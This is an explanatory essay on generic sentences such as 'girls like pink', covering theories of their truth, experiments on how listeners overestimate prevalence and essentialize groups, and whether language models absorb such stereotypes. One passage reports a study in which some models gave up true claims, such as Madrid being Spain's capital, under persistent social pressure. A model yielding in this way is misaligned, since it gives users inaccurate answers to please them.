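# Generic statements in training data and language models' stereotypes about social groups

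## What are generics, and what would it mean for a model to hold a stereotype?

Generics are sentences that generalize about a kind without a quantifier such as "all", "most" or "some". Examples are "tigers have stripes", "mosquitoes carry malaria" and "girls like pink". English speakers use them as readily about women, Muslims, scientists or Italians as about animals, metals or tools. Some psychologists argue that generics lead people, especially young children, to see social groups as more uniform and more deeply different from one another than they are. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of human writing that include generics. They might therefore acquire exaggerated beliefs about social groups, partly because of the grammar of that writing. To test whether they do, researchers first need to define "generic",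 "stereotype" and "belief" precisely.

### Sentences without a number

Nearly every tiger has stripes, but people also accept "mosquitoes carry malaria," even though only about one mosquito in a hundred does, according to Leslie (2015) in *Generics Oversimplified*. Most speakers could probably not give a figure for girls and pink, and the generic doesn't supply one. A large share is not enough to make a generic acceptable either. Leslie notes that over eighty percent of books are paperbacks, yet people judge "books are paperbacks" to be false. Linguists and philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a generic true. It is much less controversial that generics leave the number open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives a test that shows this. "Most ravens are black" answers the question of how many ravens are black, but "ravens are black" does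 not.

A quantified statement is a generalization that specifies how many members it covers, using "all", "most", "some" or a percentage. People don't treat a generic as a quantified statement with the quantifier left out. *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) gives a political example. When people learn that 25 percent of Democrats support affirmative action, they tend to reject, correctly, the statement "most Democrats support affirmative action". But they accept "Democrats support affirmative action", provided they also know that only 5 percent of Republicans do.

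Generics also differ from reports about individuals. "This girl likes pink" is about one girl, and "the dogs on my street have four legs" is about some particular dogs. In a generic, as Rhodes and colleagues put it, the noun refers to a category as an abstract whole. The trouble is that no form of words in English belongs to generics alone. Every form that can express one can also express something else, as these pairs from their paper show:

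| Form | Generic | Not generic |
|---|---|---|
| Bare plural (no article) | Birds lay eggs | Birds are singing outside my window |
| "A" with a singular noun | A cat is a feline | A cat showed up on my doorstep |
| "The" with a singular noun | The lion is a majestic beast | The lion roared loudly |
| Mass noun | Milk is white | Milk spilled on the carpet |
| Pronoun | You only live once | You ran a red light back there |

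Linguists use tests to separate the two columns. One is to swap in a broader noun. "Tigers are on the front lawn" implies "animals are on the front lawn", so it is about some particular tigers, but "tigers are striped" does not imply "animals are striped", so it is generic. Another test is to insert "usually", which barely changes "tigers are striped" but turns "tigers are on the front lawn" into a much stranger claim. Both tests require a judgement about meaning, so searching for a word is not a reliable way to count the generics in a large body of text.

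The forms are not quite interchangeable. "Madrigals are popular" sounds right, and so does "a madrigal is polyphonic", but "a madrigal is popular" sounds wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this to a restriction that linguists have noticed since the 1970s, which is that the form with "a" has to express a rule or a property that is somehow essential to the kind. This can matter a lot when the subject is people. "A boy doesn't cry" sounds more like an instruction than a remark about how often boys cry.

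A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as "some", "might" or "the study suggests". Hedges and quantifiers partly overlap. "Some girls like pink" is both a quantified statement and a hedged version of "girls like pink". "Girls might like pink" is also hedged, but it has no quantifier.

### Stereotypes and essences

A stereotype is a generalized belief about the members of a social group. It can be flattering ("Italians cook well"), and it can be roughly accurate. A stereotype is overgeneralized when it goes beyond the facts, for example by overstating the share of members with the trait, or by still influencing a judgement about one person despite good evidence that she is different.

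Generics could encourage such beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments in which people learned what percentage of an unfamiliar animal kind had some property. They often accepted the generic at 50 or 30 percent, and sometimes at 10. Other people, who heard the generic and had to guess the percentage, gave very high figures, often 100. A speaker with a minority in mind can thus lead a listener to believe that nearly all members of a kind have the property, without either of them misusing the language. The animals were invented, though, and people's estimates for familiar kinds can be more realistic.

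Essentialism is a further, stronger belief that a category is a natural kind whose members share a hidden nature that causes their traits. Rhodes and colleagues divide it into two beliefs that people can hold separately. The first, about the kind, is that the group has a real, strict boundary that nobody crosses. The second, about the cause, is that something like blood or genes makes members what they are.

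Someone can hold a stereotype about a group without believing that anything inborn explains it. A person may believe that most primary-school teachers are women and put it down entirely to pay, history and who got encouraged to apply. A generic can even name an outside cause, as "Black people face discrimination" does. People can also essentialize a group without a particular stereotype in mind. They may be sure that the group has some deep nature before they have any idea what it is or which traits it explains, which is why psychologists call essentialism a placeholder. Whether generics push people from a generalization to an essentialist belief is a contested experimental question. For models, "the model stereotypes girls" could describe two different findings, which need separate tests: a model might estimate that 95 percent of girls like pink, or it might explain a girl's liking for pink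 by her biology.

### What a language model is

In the strict sense, a language model is a mathematical function. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes it as taking in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returning a probability for each possible next token. Developers train it on a huge amount of text, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is called a base model.

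Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to such a model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the word in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

Suppose a model gives "pink" a probability of 1/8 after "girls like" and "welding" a probability of 1/4096. The surprisals are 3 bits and 12 bits. Training a base model means lowering the average surprisal of its training text, so surprisal is a natural measure of what the model absorbed. But low surprisal is not the same as agreement, since "pink" might be unsurprising because many writers assert that girls like it or because many quote the phrase to complain about it.

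An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests, typically using examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own attempts. Given "Do girls like pink?", a base model may well continue with another question, since questions often come in lists, while an instruction-tuned model answers and quite possibly adds that tastes vary. That addition could reflect a real change in how the model treats girls, or only a change in how politely it answers, so we can't conclude much about one type of model from results on the other.

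The text that a user supplies is called the prompt. A chatbot takes turns with the user, sampling each reply one token at a time, and this doesn't change the model's parameters. Generics in the training data do change the parameters and so affect all later conversations, while generics in a prompt affect only the current one. A model could therefore misread a generic in a prompt without having formed any lasting belief from the generics in its training.

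### What "the model believes" can mean

Here, a model belief is a stable pattern of treating a claim as true across a model's answers, inferences and internal states. Completing "girls like" with "pink" is not enough to count as a belief, and neither is correctly reporting that the stereotype exists. A model that believed girls like pink would give that answer across different wordings of the question, and would also use the claim when answering other questions, such as what to buy a niece whose tastes are unknown. Calling this pattern a belief implies nothing about whether the model has experiences.

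Philosophers have proposed similar terms. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, suggests writing "belief*" for belief that doesn't imply consciousness. His conditions for a language model include that it consistently outputs the claim when asked about it directly, and that it often produces text consistent with the claim when the claim is relevant to another topic. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether they are real beliefs. The part about internal states is harder to make precise. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose four standards for it: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and whether the model uses the representation.

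Some researchers object to the word "belief" even with these precautions. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan argues that a bare model only predicts sequences, and that a simple question-answering system built on one does not, properly speaking, have beliefs. Shanahan's later note explains that nobody can ask such a system to go and check whether a nearby pot is full of water, whereas we normally apply the word "belief" to creatures that check things and change their behaviour accordingly. Shanahan adds that this is advice about using a word rather than a metaphysical claim, and that less caution is needed as systems gain vision, web access, the ability to run code, or a body. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, raise a more practical concern. They accept that human-like terms are often useful, but argue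 that the assumptions behind them can narrow research, for instance by making it seem obvious that tests designed for people should suit models too. Giving models stereotype questionnaires written for people could easily be a case of this mistake.

On the other side, Goldstein and Levinstein try to answer several of the sceptical arguments, including the claim that a system trained only on text cannot understand the world outside it. The most direct evidence that "belief" is a useful word for describing models comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They used some of a model's answers to infer a single number, its degree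 of belief about the case, and used that number to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. These results are good support for attributing beliefs to capable models, but the beliefs were about particular patients, players and experiments, and a belief about a whole social group might behave differently.

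It seems reasonable to call a stereotype "stable" if it persists across ordinary rewordings and ordinary tasks, since that is how most users will encounter the model. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) describes attempts to argue 16 models out of five elementary claims, including that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. Some attempts succeeded. For example, some models accepted Barcelona as the capital after the researchers insisted that friends ought to trust each other. Newer models sometimes held out longer, and the paper does not conclude that models have no core beliefs. But if even arithmetic can give way to persistent pressure, it would be unreasonable to require a stereotype to survive it.

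### From text to readers

The worry about generics and models is really a chain of four claims:

1. Generics about social groups are frequent in the text that models learn from.
2. Models learn something from those generics in particular.
3. Models overgeneralize about groups as a result.
4. The models' answers affect what readers believe.

Each link needs its own evidence. Rhodes and colleagues report that generics are common in parents' conversations with young children, but web pages, novels and scientific papers use language differently, so researchers need to count generics there too. The second claim is causal and probably the hardest to establish. Training text also contains many stories about individual nurses and engineers, and a model could learn a skewed picture of both professions from those alone. To isolate the effect of generics, a researcher would have to change them and keep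 everything else the same.

How models handle generics in general is relevant to the third. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models and found that most of them either read generics as universal statements or failed to separate what follows by default from what follows strictly. This makes overgeneralization more plausible. But the study tested reasoning from sentences in a prompt, and a model can make such errors about birds while having quite moderate beliefs about women.

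The last claim is about people again, but the experiments on generics and social groups have mostly used human speakers or picture books. Rhodes and colleagues describe one in which children who heard that members of one invented group were good at painting concluded that members of another group were not. They did so reliably only when they thought the speaker was knowledgeable about both groups. How much a chatbot's generics influence its readers may likewise depend on how knowledgeable they think it is.

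## How many members of a group does a generic speak for?

A generic leaves the number open, yet people sort generics into true and false fairly confidently, and the sorting doesn't follow the numbers. The standard example is a pair. Almost everyone accepts "ducks lay eggs", while "ducks are female" sounds wrong. But only mature, fertile females lay eggs, so there are more female ducks than egg-laying ducks. A rule that a generic is true once some fixed share of members have the property can't accept the first sentence and reject the second. Other familiar cases cause similar trouble:

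| Sentence | Share of members with the property | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tigers have stripes | Nearly all | True |
| Ducks lay eggs | Under half | True |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | About 1 percent | True |
| Ducks are female | About half | False or odd |
| Canadians are right-handed | About 80 percent | False |
| Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers | All nine, let us suppose | False |

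The last case comes from the linguist Ariel Cohen. Even if every current justice happened to have an even number, the sentence would still sound false.

People's judgments are less clear-cut than the table suggests. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* cites an experiment in which adults accepted generics like "tigers have stripes" 96 percent of the time, ones like "ducks lay eggs" 85 percent, and ones like "sharks attack people" 77 percent. In *The Language of Generalization* (Tessler and Goodman, 2019), about half of the American adults surveyed online agreed with "robins are female." *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) reports a survey on the literature's stock examples, in which people accepted some of them less than expected. A theory of generics should therefore explain degrees of acceptance, and basing one on a few sentences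 that theorists find obvious is risky.

### A silent quantifier

On the standard view, a generic contains a quantifier that nobody pronounces, which linguists write as "Gen". Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Generic Excluded Middle*, describes it as joining two clauses. One, the restrictor, picks out the cases to consider, and the other, the matrix, states what holds of them:

Gen x [x is a raven] [x is black]

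Some ambiguous sentences support this analysis. "Typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific" can mean that typhoons in general start there, or that the region is one where typhoons tend to start. Sentences with a quantifier that is pronounced often have the same ambiguity. In the theory, the reading depends on which of the two clauses contains "typhoons".

A minority of philosophers think there is no Gen. They point out that no known language has a word for it, and they take "ravens are black" to attribute a property directly to the kind, as "dodos are extinct" does. Kirkpatrick objects that this view gives the wrong result for pairs of opposites. If "ducks are female" attributed a property to the duck kind, the kind would either have that property or lack it, so either "ducks are female" or "ducks are not female" would have to be true, but neither seems to be. Kirkpatrick argues that defenders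 of the view can avoid this problem only by reintroducing quantification or by accepting some strange metaphysics.

Even if Gen exists, it still needs a definition. The simplest proposal is that it means something close to "most", so that a generic is true when more than half of the group's members have the property. This gives the right result for tigers but the wrong one for almost every other sentence in the table. It wrongly makes "ducks lay eggs" and "mosquitoes carry malaria" false, and the sentences about Canadians and justices true. The philosopher Bernhard Nickel added another problem case, "elephants live in Africa and Asia". That sentence is true, but it is impossible for more than half of all elephants to live in Africa and more than half to live in Asia.

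Cohen repairs the majority view in two ways. The first is to count only the members that could have one of the alternatives a property brings to mind. The alternatives to laying eggs are other ways of producing young, such as giving birth. Male ducks do none of these things, so they aren't counted, and most of the remaining ducks lay eggs. The alternative to being female is being male, so males are counted for "ducks are female", and the sentence comes out false. This works for ducks, but it relies on people finding the right alternatives each time, and Tessler and Goodman complain that nobody has explained in detail how they do it.

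Cohen's other repair is to add a relative reading, on which a generic is true if a random member of the kind is more likely to have the property than a random member of the comparable kinds. Mosquitoes carry malaria more often than other animals do, so "mosquitoes carry malaria" is true even if only 1 percent of them carry it. Canadians are no more often right-handed than anybody else, so "Canadians are right-handed" is false on this reading. Cohen then has to explain why people don't use the absolute reading, which would make it true. The relative reading also seems to count too many generics about people as true. If 2 percent of one town's residents had stolen a car and 1 percent of the next town's had, "people from the first town steal cars" would be true on this reading.

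### Normal members, default generalizations and context

Other theorists explain generics by what is normal for a group instead of by how many members have the property. On this view, "dogs have four legs" means roughly that all normal dogs do, so a dog that lost a leg in an accident is no counterexample. The view also explains the example of the justices, since an even social security number is neither normal nor abnormal. The ducks are harder to explain because, as *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* points out in discussing "birds lay eggs", there is nothing abnormal about a male bird. Defenders of the view therefore have to restrict the claim to mature females. Nickel's version allows a kind several ways of being normal, which fits the example of the elephants, because living in Africa and living in Asia are both normal for an elephant. It is much less clear in what way carrying malaria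 is normal for a mosquito.

Someone who accepts "boys don't cry" because they think normal boys don't cry can dismiss each boy who does as an exception. If the sentence is only about normal boys, evidence about how many boys cry hardly bears on whether it is true.

Sarah-Jane Leslie, whose figures for mosquitoes and paperbacks appeared earlier, starts from psychology instead. Infants generalize from a few individuals to a kind long before they can count, and Leslie proposes that generics express the output of this default mechanism. Quantifiers, on this account, tell the listener to do something more difficult. Tessler and Goodman summarize the conditions under which the mechanism accepts a generic:

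- If the property is characteristic (part of what the kind is) or striking (dangerous or appalling), it is enough that some members have it, provided the others merely lack it and don't have a rival property in its place.
- If the property is neither characteristic nor striking, almost all members must have it.

The account separates the two duck sentences because male ducks merely fail to lay eggs, but they have a rival property to being female, which is being male. Uninfected mosquitoes merely lack malaria, and malaria is dangerous, so a few infected ones are enough to make the mosquito sentence true. Being right-handed is neither characteristic of Canadians nor striking, so the sentence about them would be true only if almost all were right-handed, and 80 percent is too few. The account therefore gets most of the table right, but its second condition, taken at face value, makes the sentence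 about the justices true, since all nine have the property.

The best evidence for a default comes from children. *Do all ducks lay eggs?* (Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg, 2011) describes an earlier study that asked three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults questions such as "do shoes have laces?", "do all shoes have laces?" and "do some shoes have laces?" The four-year-olds and adults answered the three forms differently. The three-year-olds answered all three the way adults answered the generic. They understood "all", since they could correctly say whether all the crayons were in the box, so they seem to have replaced only quantified claims about whole categories with generics. Mandarin-speaking children did the same, and continued for about a year longer.

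The philosopher Rachel Sterken thinks that both the quantity and the relevant members vary with context. On this view, Gen is a bit like "this" or "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" might mean one thing in a travel clinic and another in a laboratory where researchers are counting infected insects. The view can accommodate every case in the table, but it predicts very little until somebody explains how context determines the quantity.

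Sterken has also defended an error theory, on which people are wrong about some of the awkward sentences. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" would then be false, and people would accept it because of a bias in how they judge generics. The choice between Leslie's view and the error theory affects how a listener can answer a prejudiced generic about crime. If Leslie is right that a few cases are enough when the property is striking, the speaker may have said something true, and the listener can object only to what it suggests. If the error theory is right, the listener can say that the generic is false.

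### A threshold the listener has to guess

Tessler and Goodman went back to explaining generics by how many members of a group have the property. In their model, a generic means that the property's prevalence is above some threshold. The threshold is 0 for "some" and one half for "most", but the language doesn't fix one for generics, so it is unknown. "Tall" works the same way, since the height that counts as tall is different for people and for buildings.

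Call the prevalence p and the threshold θ (theta). Before hearing the generic, the listener has beliefs about how common the property might be in a kind like this one. P(p), the prior, represents them as a probability for each possible prevalence. The listener also considers every threshold between 0 and 1 equally likely. After hearing the generic, the listener keeps only the combinations of prevalence and threshold that make it true:

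L(p, θ | generic) ∝ P(θ) × P(p) if p > θ, and 0 otherwise

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To find out what the listener now believes about prevalence alone, add up over all the thresholds. A prevalence of 0.9 lies above 90 percent of the possible thresholds, and a prevalence of 0.1 lies above only 10 percent of them. In general a prevalence of p makes the generic true for a share p of the thresholds, which gives

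L(p | generic) ∝ p × P(p)

So hearing a generic multiplies the listener's prior by the prevalence itself. High values gain, low values lose, and nothing above 0 is impossible.

A listener who has no idea how common the property is, and considers every prevalence equally likely, starts out expecting 50 percent. Multiplying this flat prior by the prevalence p gives a density of 2p, whose average is 2/3, so the listener now expects about 67 percent.

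Now take a listener who knows that the property is rare in any kind. A Beta(1, 99) distribution can represent this belief, since its average is 1 percent and almost all of its weight is close to 0. Multiplying it by p gives a Beta(2, 99) distribution, whose average is 2/101, or about 2 percent. The other listener's average was 67 percent after hearing the same sentence with the same meaning.

The general formula shows where the difference comes from:

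new average = old average + (variance of the prior ÷ old average)

A prior with a large variance spreads over many possible values, so the absolute size of the jump depends on how unsure the listener was.

This can mislead people about social groups. Suppose 2 percent of a religious community refuse blood transfusions, far more than in the population around them. A doctor who tells a colleague "they refuse transfusions" does no harm, because the colleague knows that refusals are rare everywhere. A student who hears the same sentence and has never thought about the matter may conclude that about two thirds of the community refuse. Both listeners understood the sentence correctly, but the student had the wrong prior and the generic contained nothing to correct it. People are most likely to make the student's mistake about groups they have seldom met.

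So far the model covers listeners. Tessler and Goodman treat judging a generic true as a speaker's decision about whether to say it or keep quiet. The speaker knows the prevalence and picks whichever option would leave a listener giving that prevalence the higher probability. When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the algebra reduces to a short rule, where m is the average that the listener expected beforehand and λ (lambda) measures how reliably the speaker picks the better option:

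probability of endorsing the generic = p^λ ÷ (p^λ + m^λ)

A generic is worth saying when the property is more common in the kind than the listener would expect. The following cases use λ = 2.47, which Tessler and Goodman estimated from their data. The prevalences and expectations are rough, illustrative values.

| Sentence | Prevalence | Listener's expectation | Probability of endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
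| Ducks lay eggs | 40% | 15% | 92% |
| Ducks are female | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 1% | 0.2% | 98% |
| Kangaroos have spots | 5% | 25% | 2% |

"Ducks are female" would be accepted about half the time because a listener would learn nothing from it, and about half of the people in the experiment did accept the matching sentence about robins. The kangaroo sentence describes a property five times as prevalent as the one in the mosquito sentence, but it would be rejected because a listener would take it to mean that spots are common among kangaroos.

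To test the model, Tessler and Goodman asked 96 people to agree or disagree with thirty generics about animals. Another 57 people estimated what percentage of various animals had each property, and their estimates supplied the prevalences and the priors. Prevalence alone explained 51 percent of the variance in agreement overall, but almost none of it among generics about properties of middling prevalence. Adding cue validity raised the overall figure to 73 percent, and the full model explained 99.8 percent.

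That figure has some limitations. The researchers fitted the model to the agreement data and the percentage estimates together, so it was not a prediction made in advance. A version with one fixed threshold, estimated at 34 percent, already explained 93 percent of the variance once they allowed for some random answers. But it missed finer distinctions. For example, it rated "tigers eat people" as highly as "peacocks have beautiful feathers", though 69 percent of people accepted the first and 99 percent the second. All thirty sentences were also about animals, and people's expectations about animals are easier to measure than their expectations about social groups.

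To deal with the justices, Tessler and Goodman's model also has to define prevalence as the speaker's estimate of the probability that the *next* member will have the property. Nobody thinks that an even number helps anyone onto the Supreme Court, so the probability for the next justice is about one half, whatever the current nine are like. This definition is sensible, but it means that two people who agree on every statistic about a group can disagree about a generic because they explain the statistics differently.

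### How common and how distinctive

Ryu and colleagues (2022) took a simpler approach and asked people for ratings. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, describe the study because they put the same items to language models. One question measured prevalence by asking how likely a duck is to lay eggs, with answers from 0 to 100. Another measured cue validity, or how strongly having the property indicates membership of the kind, by asking how likely an egg-laying bird is to be a duck, with answers from −3 to +3. A separate group rated how acceptable each generic was, also from −3 to +3. For the 64 generics that attribute a feature to a kind, the best-fitting equation was

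A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

where A is acceptability, P is prevalence and C is cue validity. Suppose people give "mosquitoes carry malaria" a prevalence of 10 and a cue validity of 2.5. Then

A = −1.81 + 0.40 + 2.90 − 0.25 = 1.24

which is on the accepting side. The last term of the equation represents a trade-off. At the highest cue validity, raising prevalence from 10 to 90 adds only 0.8 to acceptability, while at the lowest it adds 5.6. Prevalence matters most for properties that don't distinguish the kind.

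The equation explains 55 percent of the variance in people's ratings, but it is easy to find a case it gets wrong. If "Canadians are right-handed" has a prevalence of 80 and a cue validity of −2, the predicted acceptability is about +0.7, although people reject the sentence. Abassy and colleagues suggest that the equation leaves out whether people see the property as characteristic of the kind. The equation also has trouble with the duck sentences. Among birds, laying eggs is no better a sign of being a duck than being female is, so the equation can hardly distinguish the two sentences. Comparing ducks with animals in general helps, but then the result depends on a choice of comparison group that the equation doesn't specify.

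The choice of comparison is central to *Why boys cry and don't cry* (Hoorens and colleagues, 2026), which describes people as intuitive statisticians who by default compare how common a feature is in the target group with how common it is in an alternative group. Before making that comparison, the listener has to decide whether the sentence states a rule or describes the group. Somebody who hears "boys don't cry" as a rule will endorse or reject the rule, which can be mistaken for a judgement about truth. Somebody who hears it as a description may find it true because boys cry less than girls, and may also accept "boys cry" because plenty of boys do.

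An experiment by some of the same researchers gives less support to comparison than one might expect. In *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026) used invented groups of aliens so that existing stereotypes wouldn't affect the ratings. On each trial, students in Belgium saw two groups of 180 members and how many in each group had a feature. They then rated whether a generic about one of the groups, the target, was a justifiable conclusion. The feature occurred in roughly 25, 50 or 75 percent of the target group. It was about 20 percentage points more common there than in the other group, equally common in both, or about 20 points less common. Half of the features were dangerous. The team preregistered its hypotheses and analyses, and 175 students remained after the planned exclusions.

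Prevalence in the target group affected the ratings far more than the comparison with the other group did. On a scale from −3 to +3, ratings averaged 1.40 at 75 percent prevalence, −0.16 at 50 percent and −1.31 at 25 percent. The comparison with the other group moved the average only from −0.15 to 0.11. Hermans and colleagues also compared several formulas with the ratings. Prevalence in the target group alone explained 66 percent of the variance. *Generics and Alternatives* (2020) proposes measuring how assertable a generic is by subtracting the other group's prevalence from the target group's. This difference explained less than 1 percent of the variance.

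Comparison may matter more than this result suggests. A gap of 20 points is small compared with the gap between mosquitoes and other animals, and the researchers couldn't widen it without running out of room at the low end of the scale. The students also had exact counts and had to say what the data justified, which probably encouraged them to rely on the numbers. In ordinary conversation, people may have only a rough sense that one group does something more than another.

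Danger made even less difference. The students rated dangerous generics higher only when about half of the group had the feature, at −0.09 against −0.23. Leslie's theory predicts the largest effect for rare features, but there was none at 25 percent. In three experiments, Mirabile and colleagues found that danger raises acceptance, but by less than earlier work had suggested. One reason for the earlier results may be that dangerous properties also tend to be unusual. Hardly any animals carry malaria or maul children, so a theory based only on distinctiveness also predicts that people will accept such generics on few cases. Danger may still matter more for real groups that people fear, which none of these experiments tested.

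### What speakers need and what listeners infer

The experiments mentioned earlier suggest that people will accept a generic when a low percentage of the group has the property, but will infer a high percentage from the same generic. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman reported this asymmetry in 2010, and *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) explains how it was measured. Some people saw percentages and judged the generics, and the researchers averaged the percentages at which each person answered "true". Other people read only the generics and estimated the percentages. The averages were about 70 percent for acceptance and about 95 percent for the estimates.

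The average of 70 doesn't show that people required 70 percent before accepting the generic. The percentages on offer were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, so a person who accepted the generic every time would score 50, and one who accepted it from 50 percent upwards would score 70. The two tasks produce different kinds of number, so a comparison with quantified statements is essential. Cimpian and colleagues ran one with "most", and the averages from the two tasks were about the same. Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, dispute that the asymmetry is special to generics and report it for quantified statements too. If they are right, replacing a generic with "most" would remove less of the problem than it seems to.

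Cella and colleagues tested whether the asymmetry also holds for groups of people. It could be larger for human groups, because stereotypes often go beyond the evidence, or smaller, because people know that humans vary more than, for instance, skunks do. In their second study, 213 American adults read about either animals or people on a remote island the size of Alaska. The sentences were the same for both, such as "Xs sleep under trees", with an invented name in place of X. The gap between acceptance and estimates was large for both, and the researchers found no difference between animals and people.

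In a follow-up, participants who learned only that three members of a group had a property extended it less readily to other members when the group was human. So they did expect people to vary, and a generic seems to have overridden that expectation. This counts against Tessler and Goodman's model, in which a listener's prior about a group should still affect the estimate after a generic. The model did better on dangerous properties, for which listeners gave lower estimates than for neutral ones, as it predicts for properties that people expect to be rare.

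The results are mixed on whether speakers need less evidence to accept a generic about people than one about animals. In the third study, when only 10 percent of members had the property, participants were 17 points more likely to accept the generic if it was about people. When 70 percent or more had it, they were about 9 to 13 points less likely to. The pattern was similar but weaker in the second study. In a fourth, which used different properties, participants were somewhat more likely to accept generics about people at every level. All of the groups were invented, which helps isolate the effect of the grammar but leaves out the beliefs that people already hold about groups such as women or immigrants.

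### "All ducks lay eggs"

Listeners who take a generic to cover nearly everyone might also accept the matching "all" statement. Leslie and colleagues report earlier data in which adults agreed about half the time that "all ducks lay eggs" and that "all horses give live birth". They use the term "generic overgeneralization effect" for accepting a false "all" statement because the matching generic is true. Leslie's default hypothesis predicts this effect because checking whether every duck lays eggs takes effort, and people who want to avoid that judge the generic instead.

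People might accept "all ducks lay eggs" because they forget about male ducks, take "all ducks" to mean all species of duck, or silently leave the males out. The four experiments by Leslie and colleagues address these explanations. Participants often accepted such universals despite knowing that only one sex had the property. The effect persisted when they had just judged that male ducks don't lay eggs, and when the experimenters offered them a correct alternative such as "some ducks do not lay eggs". The researchers also concluded that participants were neither interpreting the statements as being about species nor thinking only of females.

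The last point is open to some doubt. When Tessler and Goodman asked people what percentage of robins lay eggs, the answers clustered at 50 percent, with a second cluster at 100. Some of the people who answered 100 were probably thinking only of females, even though the question asked about the whole species. If people do this when they fill in a table of numbers, they could well do it when they hear "all ducks". They would then be misunderstanding which ducks the sentence covers, without falsely believing that males lay eggs.

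The effect also seems to depend on the property. Leslie and colleagues expected it mainly for characteristic properties that only some members have, such as laying eggs for ducks and having manes for lions, and the earlier data pointed the same way. "All sharks attack swimmers" is too obviously false, because a shark that leaves swimmers alone isn't odd. For stereotypes, this suggests that how common a trait is may be a poor guide to the risk of overgeneralizing. A generic about women would be most likely to be taken as a claim about all women when the listener already considers the trait part of what women are, and less likely when the trait is merely common among women.

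Explicit quantifiers do not fully protect against this, since people can forget them. In a memory study that Leslie and colleagues cite, adults and young children frequently misremembered statements about categories with "all" or "most" as generics. Tessler and Goodman, describing the same research, add that people did not make the opposite mistake. A listener who hears "most" may therefore remember a generic, and may repeat it to someone who never heard the "most".

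## Does generic language make people see groups as having an essence?

A child who hears "girls like pink" may overestimate how many girls do. She may also conclude that girls have an inborn taste for pink, or that girls and boys are fundamentally different kinds of people. The last two conclusions are essentialist, and psychologists disagree about how far generics cause them. Most experiments on this question use invented groups, because even four-year-olds already have beliefs about real groups such as girls.

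### The Zarpies

Much of the later work builds on a 2012 paper by Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek. Preschool children and adults read a picture book about an invented people, the Zarpies. Each page showed one Zarpie with some peculiar habit, and the text came in three versions:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Generic | Zarpies sleep in tall trees |
| Specific, with the group's name | This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees |
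| Specific, without the name | This one sleeps in tall trees |

The first two versions both name the group, so the name can't explain a difference between them. The third shows whether the name has its own effect.

Afterwards the participants answered questions meant to reveal essentialism. Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo, in *When Generic Language does not Promote Psychological Essentialism*, sort these into questions about explanation, generalization and inheritance. An explanation question asks why a Zarpie does something. A generalization question asks whether other Zarpies will do it too. An inheritance question describes a child who has a Zarpie birth mother but grows up with an adoptive mother from another group, and asks which mother the child will take after. Someone who thinks being a Zarpie is biologically inherited will choose the birth mother.

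Children and adults gave more essentialist answers after the generic version than after either of the others, even though the sentences only described habits such as sleeping in trees. Rhodes and colleagues, reviewing this and similar experiments, report that the effect lasts for at least several days. It appears in adults and in children aged four to nine, and begins to emerge between two and a half and three. Leshin and colleagues found it again in 2021 in a large, preregistered online experiment. Children who had heard generics were more inclined to think that Zarpies behave as they do because they are Zarpies, that they cannot change this behaviour, that parents pass it on, and that the whole group shares it.

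The 2012 paper also tested whether essentialist beliefs affect how people talk. The researchers led some parents to hold essentialist views about Zarpies, then observed them talking about the group with their children. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, reports that this more than doubled how often the parents used generics about Zarpies. If both findings hold, parents can pass an essentialist belief to their children without stating it. A parent who thinks of the group as a natural kind talks about it in generics, and the child who hears them comes to think of the group the same way.

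### Generics as a signal that a kind is real

Rhodes and colleagues explain these results by what children infer from a generic about the category itself. By about two and a half, children can tell that "boys play baseball" is about boys in general rather than particular boys. They then assume that the category "boys" exists objectively in the world and that speakers choose their words on purpose. A parent describing only one child could have said "this boy plays baseball", and a parent who thought sex was irrelevant could have said "kids play baseball". Choosing "boys" therefore suggests to children that there is something distinctive about boys.

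Children also have their own expectation that some social categories, though not all, mark deep differences between people, and they look for clues about which ones do. A generic is a strong clue, and it works best for categories with a simple name, such as "boys" or "Muslims". Rhodes and colleagues don't expect a child to essentialize "hazel-eyed Brooklyn boys", however many generics she hears about them.

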